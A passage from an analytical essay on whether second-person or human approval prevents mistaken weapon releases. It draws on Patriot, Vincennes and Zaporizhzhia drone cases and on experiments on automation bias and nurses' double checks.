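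Missed releases are under-represented too. None of the six accidents involved somebody who should have fired and didn't. Such failures are noticed when people die, as in 1987, when the American frigate *Stark* did not fire at the Iraqi missiles that hit it and 37 sailors were killed. But if a second officer's hesitation lets an attacker escape, there may be no investigation. A collection of false releases will therefore tend to understate the drawbacks of requiring each extra consent. The same problem applies to accidents in which software chose or prompted the shot, such as the Patriot shootdowns.

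Investigators also know the outcome before they begin. Knowing that the helicopters were Black Hawks, they can easily pick out the person who might have said so, and may underestimate how ordinary that person's silence seemed at the time. A claim that a second person "would have stopped it" is therefore an estimate, even in an official report.

The cases can be used to compare different kinds of second check. The table shows what each rule required and who had information that could have prevented the mistake.

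| Case | Did the rules require a second person? | Who had the better information? | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2016 | Yes, a supervisor | The supervisor, who knew the missiles were live | He had left the room |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Yes, the command centre | Probably the centre | The message didn't get through, and the launcher worked without a reply |
| Hawaii, 2018 | No | Colleagues who knew it was a drill | The system let one officer send the alert |
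| Germanwings, 2015 | No | The captain | He was behind a locked door |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | The lead pilot asked for confirmation | The AWACS crew | Nobody told the pilots |
| Minot, 2007 | Yes, several checkers | Anyone who looked through the window | Each relied on earlier checks |

Two of the four one-person accidents happened under rules that called for someone else's involvement. They are evidence against one-person release, if that means a system that one person can operate, but they are equally evidence against two-person rules that exist only on paper. Counting them as evidence for only one side would bias the comparison.

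In all six cases, somebody within reach knew, or could easily have found out, that the action was a mistake. The second check failed when that person was absent, couldn't communicate, or had no way to block the action. It failed just as badly when people were present but left the judgement to someone else. On this evidence, a designer who can make only one improvement should require the second person to check the information separately and consent before anything happens, rather than add a third person.

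## Accidents where a machine chose or prompted the shot

Software played a larger part in the cases below than in the six accidents above. It labelled two allied jets over Iraq and Kuwait as missiles, and it probably picked the final target in a fatal drone strike in Ukraine. In the Iran Air disaster of 1988, by contrast, the crew got the main facts wrong even though the computer's data on them was correct. A South African gun accident is often grouped with these cases, although it isn't clear that software chose anything.

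### A Tornado taken for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew had mistaken it for an anti-radiation missile, which destroys a radar by homing in on its transmissions.

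According to the public summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically with a code, but it received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The summary doesn't name the operating mode, but it describes the launch as the crew's act, so by its account the machine prompted the shot and people approved it.

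The software applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a descending Tornado happened to meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery got no answer from the Tornado's transponder. It could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The transponder also had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have answered in Mode 1 either, so the missing codes may have mattered less than the inquiry's list of causes suggests.

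The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working by itself, not that a machine was in charge. The crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had seen it.

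American investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of several causes, along with Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training. The British explanation is more convincing, because transponders sometimes fail, and a system that treats the lack of a reply as evidence of hostility needs some other way to protect friendly aircraft.

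A second person at the same console would probably have approved the shot, since both would have seen the same symbol and had the same training. Someone at headquarters with the full air picture might well have objected. Waiting would probably also have prevented the accident. The inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

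### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that their solution was to let batteries leave the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

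On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

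The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile's predicted position, its seeker began to search for a target. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's jet.

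The standby rule was supposed to restore human control over firing. It failed because returning a launcher to ready both prepared it to fire and gave it permission to fire. A separate command to fire would have given the director another chance to question the track, although he might still have believed it.

A military investigation found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If interference between the batteries' radars created the track, both reports had the same cause, and the second added very little confirmation. This is the same problem of correlated error that arises with two officers.

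An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley disagreed because he thought the board was judging with hindsight, when the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible." Elish's crumple zone fits this case fairly well, because the director had authority over the launchers but a poor understanding of what his order would cause the machine to do.

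### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Supporters of automatic modes can fairly cite this record.

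But the same crews were working under about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile they engaged. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to only one per 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements American units carried out. Halving the number of mistakes would still have left one in ten engagements wrong. With only nine real missiles, getting below 1% would have required the system to shoot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights. The flight total overstates the number of aircraft that came near a battery, so the per-flight rates are rough. The board likewise concluded that with possibly millions of observations of friendly aircraft, even a very rare failure could cause a shootdown.

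The board's public summary shows that human checking failed twice, but not how often it worked, because it gives no count of the false tracks that crews recognised and ignored.

The board identified three shortfalls. First, the Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack far better than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

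In a third incident, a machine prompted the pilot it was tracking to fire. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile site and fired at it, destroying the battery, according to *Machine Failing*. Nobody was hurt.

Patriot has also failed to stop a real attack. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after the local Patriot system failed to intercept it. A timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely enough to hit them. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists had already written a fix but gave it little priority, because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Requiring a person to approve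 each shot would not have helped, because approval would not have corrected the tracking error.

### Who learned what from Patriot

Hawley traces the shootdowns to a choice, made decades earlier, to base Patriot's automatic mode on Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war people would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets, so in the terms of the envelope argument, designers had moved the automatic mode into an envelope with many more innocent objects.

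When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. Success against Scuds in 1991 made it more willing to use the mode, despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper. By 2003, the officers in charge had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied, the Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

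Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". He also quotes unclassified passages from the Defense Science Board's full report, which recommended a shift towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training exercises with confusing scenarios and surprises.

The most drastic change came straight after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. This was positive control in the strict sense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain such permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles for Patriot to intercept, so nobody found out how many missed releases the rule would have caused.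 The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

Other changes were less restrictive. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for battalion headquarters and software that classified objects better. The Army also added oversight to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 recurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

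He doubts that a human's presence should reassure people. He writes that for about 20 years Pentagon policy had required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot without clearly defining it, and that developers and commanders sometimes considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. This weakens any rule that only requires a person to press the button.

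Hawley would keep automatic modes because he thinks crews need them against saturation attacks. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the machine, and to practise on hard cases rather than drills.

Hawley and *Machine Failing* disagree about how avoidable the accidents were. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", a term for failures that become inevitable when many parts of a complicated system interact in unexpected ways. The ghost track fits that description. But engineers and pilots already knew about many of the identification problems, and *Machine Failing* argues that the Army could have fixed more of them if soldiers had tried the software before its design was final. The Tornado accident supports this view, because the broad criteria and missing codes were ordinary faults that somebody could have found in advance.

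### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, where it had gone to investigate reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

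The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, which could have fired by itself in its most automatic mode, but that day Captain Will Rogers authorised the shot. Over the previous four minutes or so, his crew had told him, among other things, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, later compared such reports with the computer's recordings.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed | A likely source of the error |
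|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The aircraft was climbing, like an airliner after take-off | It was descending, like an attacking fighter | The display, a mixed-up track number or the crew's expectations |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code associated with F-14s | An operator picked up a different aircraft near the airport |

Researchers still disagree about why several people reported a descent. The Navy and Congress blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread or ignore evidence against it. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the equipment. Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to work that out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s that the system should display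 how fast altitude was changing, and recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it.

A later reconstruction found another possible cause. Aegis gives each object a track number, and it may have automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, which another American ship was using for the same aircraft. It then gave 4474 to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Or someone may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude and read that out.

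The machine's data were largely correct, but part of its design was flawed. If the track-number theory is right, the computer stored an accurate record of the airliner but made it easy for people to look up the wrong record. The crew never checked their own view against the computer's data, which they believed they were acting on.

People who favour machine release cite the case because frightened humans overrode good data. Arkin used it to illustrate how people under stress discard information that doesn't fit what they expect. Software that checked the altitude record directly would not have mistaken the climb for a dive. But Aegis might still have fired on the airliner in automatic mode, because a rule to fire at anything that came from the Iranian coast and closed on the ship could have matched a climbing Airbus too. The result would have depended on whether the rule's author had considered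 airliners.

Opponents of machine release cite the same accident because the most advanced combat system in the Navy did not prevent it. They can also point out that the ship's sensors could not show the aircraft's purpose. An officer who realised that a scheduled flight was due had a reason for doubt that radar could not provide. Somebody on the *Vincennes* did suggest that it might be a commercial aircraft, but Rogers still fired.

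The case is also a problem for those who want a single accountable human to make the decision. Everyone knew that Rogers had made it, but the Navy did not punish him, and the United States paid compensation in 1996 without accepting legal liability. The inquiry looked mainly at the people on the ship. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the inquiry's report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

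The case also reflects poorly on two-person control. Rogers told his superiors by radio that he intended to fire, and they agreed on condition that he first warn the aircraft. They had only the *Vincennes* crew's information to judge from, so they repeated the crew's mistake. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, later wrote that he had followed the same aircraft and did not think it was a threat. Requiring his agreement would probably have saved the airliner, because he had judged the aircraft independently, using his own radar.

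### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatlha

In October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at the South African army's Lohatlha training ground in the Northern Cape, an anti-aircraft gun swung away from its assigned direction and fired along the line of neighbouring guns. The gun, an Oerlikon with two 35 mm barrels, killed nine soldiers and injured about 14.

Early press reports suggested that a faulty computer had taken control of the gun, and some called it a robot cannon. The idea had some basis, because a computer can aim the gun using radar data. South Africa's defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small broken pin in the mechanism that moves the gun from side to side. Officials had said the gun was under manual control. Others asked whether poor maintenance or the crew's handling had contributed. A mechanical failure seems the most likely cause, because it would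 explain the sudden swing even if the gun was under manual control.

Even if the software theory is correct, this accident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the gun identified the soldiers as a target or selected anything to engage. It pointed in the wrong direction while it was firing. Few people would call it an autonomous decision if a truck with a jammed accelerator killed someone in much the same way.

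The accident bears on the difference between the authority to fire and the ability to fire. The officers had approved live fire, so another approval beforehand would not have prevented the accident. A solid barrier that stopped the barrels from turning towards the other crews would have helped whatever the cause. An emergency stop might not have been fast enough. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, so the pair fire roughly 18 a second. Some accounts describe a burst of about 20 rounds, which would have lasted a little over a second. Others say the gun emptied its magazines, which held 500 rounds in total and would have taken nearly half a minute to fire.

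### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two deaths and nine injuries.

Seven weeks later The New York Times published an investigation that described the drone as guided by artificial intelligence. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told the newspaper that Russian operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, and that its onboard software then chose what to hit there. They thought the software was searching for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and several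 other outlets summarised the investigation.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence. The drones, a cheap type called the Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted contents included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

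The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone can also follow a programmed route without choosing a target. The Nvidia computer makes image recognition possible but has many other uses. The code is the most important evidence because only it directly concerns the choice of target. The public account of the code comes from Ukrainian experts.

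The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers inside two Molniya drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. Rzeczpospolita says these two drones came from earlier attacks. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, although the investigators said they had examined it. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting.

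There is therefore good evidence that Russia was sending drones with onboard image recognition to Zaporizhzhia. The fatal drone was probably one of them, though this is less certain. It hit the wall and never reached the propane tanks, so the claim that it had already picked them out remains an inference. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that the attack would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone if the findings were confirmed.

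How much the machine decided depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software selected only the point of impact, as a cruise missile's guidance system might. If the target was a propane tank, the machine chose it, and the drone meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Either way, the drone had more freedom than one with terminal autonomy and less than one that searches a city for victims.

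A human made the most important decision, which was to attack a petrol station where civilians were likely to be. A pilot with a live video link could have seen the people and turned away, or at least steered around the wall. But somebody had already accepted the danger to civilians, so a Russian pilot might well have carried on, and a second pilot with the same orders would probably have made no difference. Sparrow's responsibility gap is small here because investigators could in principle ask who programmed the route.

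The strike matters mainly because more may follow, since such drones are cheap and hard to jam. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukrainian forces are testing their own target-selecting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August.

### Where another approval would have helped

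The estimates in the table, like those for the earlier accidents, rely on hindsight. The effect of requiring a second person's approval depends mainly on whether that person has separate information.

| Case | What failed | Who held authority | Effect of one human approval | Effect of a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Transponder, classification, communication | The Patriot crew, in self-defence | None, because the crew approved a wrong label | Probably decisive from headquarters with the full air picture, unlikely at the same console |
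| F/A-18, 2003 | Sensor, mode, communication | The tactical director, but the computer fired once a launcher was ready | A separate order to fire might have prevented the launch | Probably helpful from someone with an unaffected radar |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Judgement and display, perhaps communication | The captain, with his superiors' agreement | None, because he relied on false reports | None from his superiors, probably decisive from the captain of the *Sides* |
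| Lohatlha, 2007 | Probably a mechanical part, possibly software | The officers in charge of the exercise | None, because they had already approved live fire | None |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Navigation near the target, and human judgement in choosing it | Russian operators for the station, probably software for the object | Possibly helpful with live video, if the pilot was willing to abort | Little, if both accepted the station as a target |

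## Experiments on whether human checkers catch errors

A person who approves proposals from a machine or a colleague adds safety only by rejecting some of the wrong ones. Accident reports can't show how often checkers do this, but experimenters can measure it because they plant the errors and know how many there were. Nobody runs such trials with live weapons, so most of the evidence comes from students at flight simulators, members of the public looking at pictures of aircraft, and nurses preparing medicines.

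### Monitoring with an imperfect aid

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that people make when they rely on a machine. In an omission error, the person misses an event because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. When an operator must approve a weapon's shots, a commission error can lead them to approve a shot they should have refused, and an omission error can lead them to miss one they should have taken.

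Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Whenever they passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

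The aid worked properly on 88 of 100 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, although the map or gauges contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

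The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. They gave about 11 more correct responses on events where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would improve the total as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This supports giving operators a machine's advice, but not relying on them to catch its mistakes.

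The 65% figure can replace a guess in the earlier example of a weapon that fires only if a lenient computer and a human operator both approve. The computer wrongly approved 20% of false alerts, and the operator working alone wrongly approved 5%. If the operator accepts 65% of the computer's wrong approvals, the false release rate is 13% (0.20 × 0.65), compared with 5% for the operator alone. Adding the computer would reduce false releases only if the operator accepted fewer than 25% of its wrong approvals.

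To find out why people follow wrong instructions, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they mostly chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to look at the other instruments, rather than looked at them and trusted the computer more. Displaying contrary evidence next to the machine's recommendation might therefore help, but it won't always be enough. In later experiments, some people looked at a contrary reading and either discounted it or didn't take it in.

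Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would reduce these errors, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The result is a problem for defenders of a single decision-maker, because naming one responsible person may help investigators without making that person check more carefully.

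The pilots also tended to remember cues they had expected but that never appeared. An honest operator describing a mistaken shot may therefore report evidence that didn't exist, so investigators need recordings like those the Navy used after the Iran Air disaster.

### Crews of two

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then studied whether a second person would help. According to the NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the screen, but only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

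The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. On average across both groups, participants missed 1.85 of six silent events (31%) and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If the members of a pair had each missed silent events independently at that rate, the pair would have missed only about 10%.

This experiment is limited as evidence against two-person control because the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic and couldn't block the pilot's button presses, whereas a launch officer can stop a launch by withholding a key. The two students in each crew also watched the same screen. A parallel experiment with professional pilots found that crews of two still made these errors, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

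Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned how people come to rely too heavily on such aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This training didn't reduce the number of events they missed. In the example of the lenient computer, an operator who accepted wrong approvals at the lower rate would still have a false release rate of about 9%.

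### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each one, with some or all of its features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively trained and tested or still in training.

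Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right, so it must have contradicted their first answer in roughly half the rounds. If few people changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, participants changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements. But they had little reason to trust their own judgment over the adviser's, because they had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft during practice.

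People deferred to other people as well as to machines. They changed their answers more often for an AI system than for a human analyst when the adviser was still in training, but the reverse was true when the adviser was extensively trained. Participants who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly were generally harder to sway, but they changed their answers about 24% of the time on the advice of an extensively trained human analyst, as often as everyone else. An officer with a good reputation might therefore influence a skilled colleague more than a computer would.

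People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often after AI advice, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. However, the main measure counts changes of mind, including sensible ones such as correcting a wrong answer after good advice, so it doesn't show who judged best.

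All the participants answered before they saw the advice, which is one way to protect an operator's independent judgement. But they could then revise their answers, which removed some of that protection. A weapon designer who wants two separate judgements would have to lock in the operator's first answer.

The percentages measure how people treated particular aids at particular times. Skitka's aid was a message box on a 1990s computer, and most people in the 2023 survey had little experience of AI. Software now identifies many kinds of objects more accurately and can explain its answers in fluent sentences. Greater accuracy makes deference less harmful on average, but persuasive explanations could make people defer more often, including when the software is wrong.

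### Independent and primed checks

Hospitals have compared one checker with two more directly than armies have. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, each nurse compares the medicine with the prescription and works out the dose without knowing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second some or all of the answer. *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, gives an example of a primed check. A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it, which leads the colleague to expect 5 units.

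The wingman over Iraq faced a similar problem when his lead asked him to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. Priming the second checker with the first one's answer makes the two more likely to be wrong in the same cases.

Primed checks can become the norm even where the rules forbid them. In 2016 observers followed nurses in a Sydney children's hospital whose policy explained in detail why and how to check independently. Of the 3,563 observed doses that required a double check, nurses checked only 36 (1%) independently. They did primed checks on 92.5% and skipped or didn't finish the check on the rest. An administrator who looked only for two signatures would have seen very good compliance.

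Where double checks were compulsory, they made no measurable difference to errors. Observers found about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The group without a completed check was small and may have differed in other ways, so a modest benefit is possible. The study also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because so few were done.

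When the policy left the choice to the nurses, those who asked for a second check made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for those who didn't. They may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. But someone who is confidently wrong, as the officer in Hawaii may have been, won't ask for one.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists understandable reasons why nurses take shortcuts: interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes the primed checks there as "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose hadn't changed for three shifts, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A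 crew that inspects the same missiles or tests the same equipment every week could easily come to think the same way.

### How much a second nurse adds

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 systematic review, found only 13 studies and rated three of them as good. According to the review, only one of those three showed that double checks reduced errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objected that one of the three had measured only compliance and that the other two favoured double checks. That objection is fair, but two favourable studies are weak support for a rule that takes so much of nurses' time.

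One of the two was *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018). It put 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses through a simulated case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with two planted errors. Everyone in the double-check group noticed that a vial held the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-check group. Double checks caught an error in a dose based on the patient's weight 33% of the time, and single checks caught it 9% of the time.

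A larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, appeared in March 2026 and involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs in two-hour simulations, using single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others. The researchers planted 640 opportunities to detect an error among 1,160 doses.

The third column of the table shows the share of errors two people should catch if each independently catches them at the single-check rate. For example, if one person misses 46% of errors, two should miss about 21% (0.46 × 0.46) and catch 79%.

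| Trial and group | One checker caught | Two should catch if independent | Two checkers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, wrong vial | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| 2018, wrong dose | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| 2026, all nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| 2026, five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| 2026, less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

The pairs in the 2018 trial did better than would be expected if their misses were independent, perhaps because talking helped them or because the groups were small. In the larger trial, the second nurse added only about half the improvement expected under independence, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the nurses' misses. These nurses worked separately, so the likely causes are reduced effort and errors that are hard for anyone to spot.

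The less experienced nurses seem to have made less effort when someone else was also checking, which is the shirking Sagan warned about. As a pair they caught slightly fewer errors than one of them did alone. Correlation can't explain that, because even two people who always make the same mistakes do no worse than one. The difference was small enough to be chance, but these nurses also caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first, knowing that somebody would check after them. Among experienced nurses, the second check worked nearly as well as it would if the two checks were independent.

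The benefit may also look small because errors are rare. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The researchers doubted that this difference mattered much for patients. But the error rate was 29% lower with double checks, and an air force would value a similar reduction in errors such as loading nuclear warheads onto the wrong aircraft.

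A second opinion can be useful even if it isn't independent. ACEP Now's *Cross Checking Between Emergency Physicians Reduces Adverse Events* describes a randomised trial in which emergency doctors systematically cross-checked each other's cases and fewer patients came to harm. But 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* notes that the trial could not establish an effect on preventable harm. This kind of cross-checking might work better for a commander planning an air strike, who has time to discuss it with an analyst, than for a crew facing an incoming missile.

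### When a check is real

ISMP explains why separate information matters by distinguishing errors that arise within one person from errors that arise in the surroundings. If one nurse makes a calculation error, a colleague is unlikely to repeat it. If two drugs come in nearly identical boxes, both nurses may confuse them, even if they check independently. In a launch centre, misreading one character of a code is usually the first kind of error, while a false track on a shared radar display is the second kind. Hiding the first officer's answer from the second reduces copying, but the second officer can detect the false track only with a different source of information.

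Checkers also need to know what to compare. ISMP cites a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. The nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. The word "Verify" on the students' screens had no such effect, probably because it didn't specify which reading to look at. "Confirm target" is similarly vague, whereas "Read out the transponder code and the change in altitude" would make an air defence operator look at two particular facts.

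People may not follow a procedure even when it is detailed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, participants typically spotted or avoided six of eight problems but carried out only one of seven double-check steps.

Some firing decisions leave too little time for a careful second check. Independent double checks in the 2026 trial took about 5 minutes longer per set of medicines than single checks. In the Sydney hospital, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which added up to about 133 working hours a day across the hospital. A Minuteman crew could have finished its launch procedure in less than 5 minutes, and the ship in the earlier example had 15 seconds for all its approvals against fast missiles. Checks of weapons in storage and decisions to strike first can take as long as a nurse's check. But the ship's crew would have to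 do most of its checking before the attack, for example by testing the software and removing airliners from the list of possible targets.

There is less evidence on the power to refuse, because these experiments didn't compare checkers who could block an action with checkers who could only object. ISMP reports that failed checks often involve deference, in which a nurse hesitates to question a senior colleague or drops a doubt too easily. A separate key lets a junior officer refuse, but the officer must also believe that refusing won't end their career.

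### Practising with planted errors

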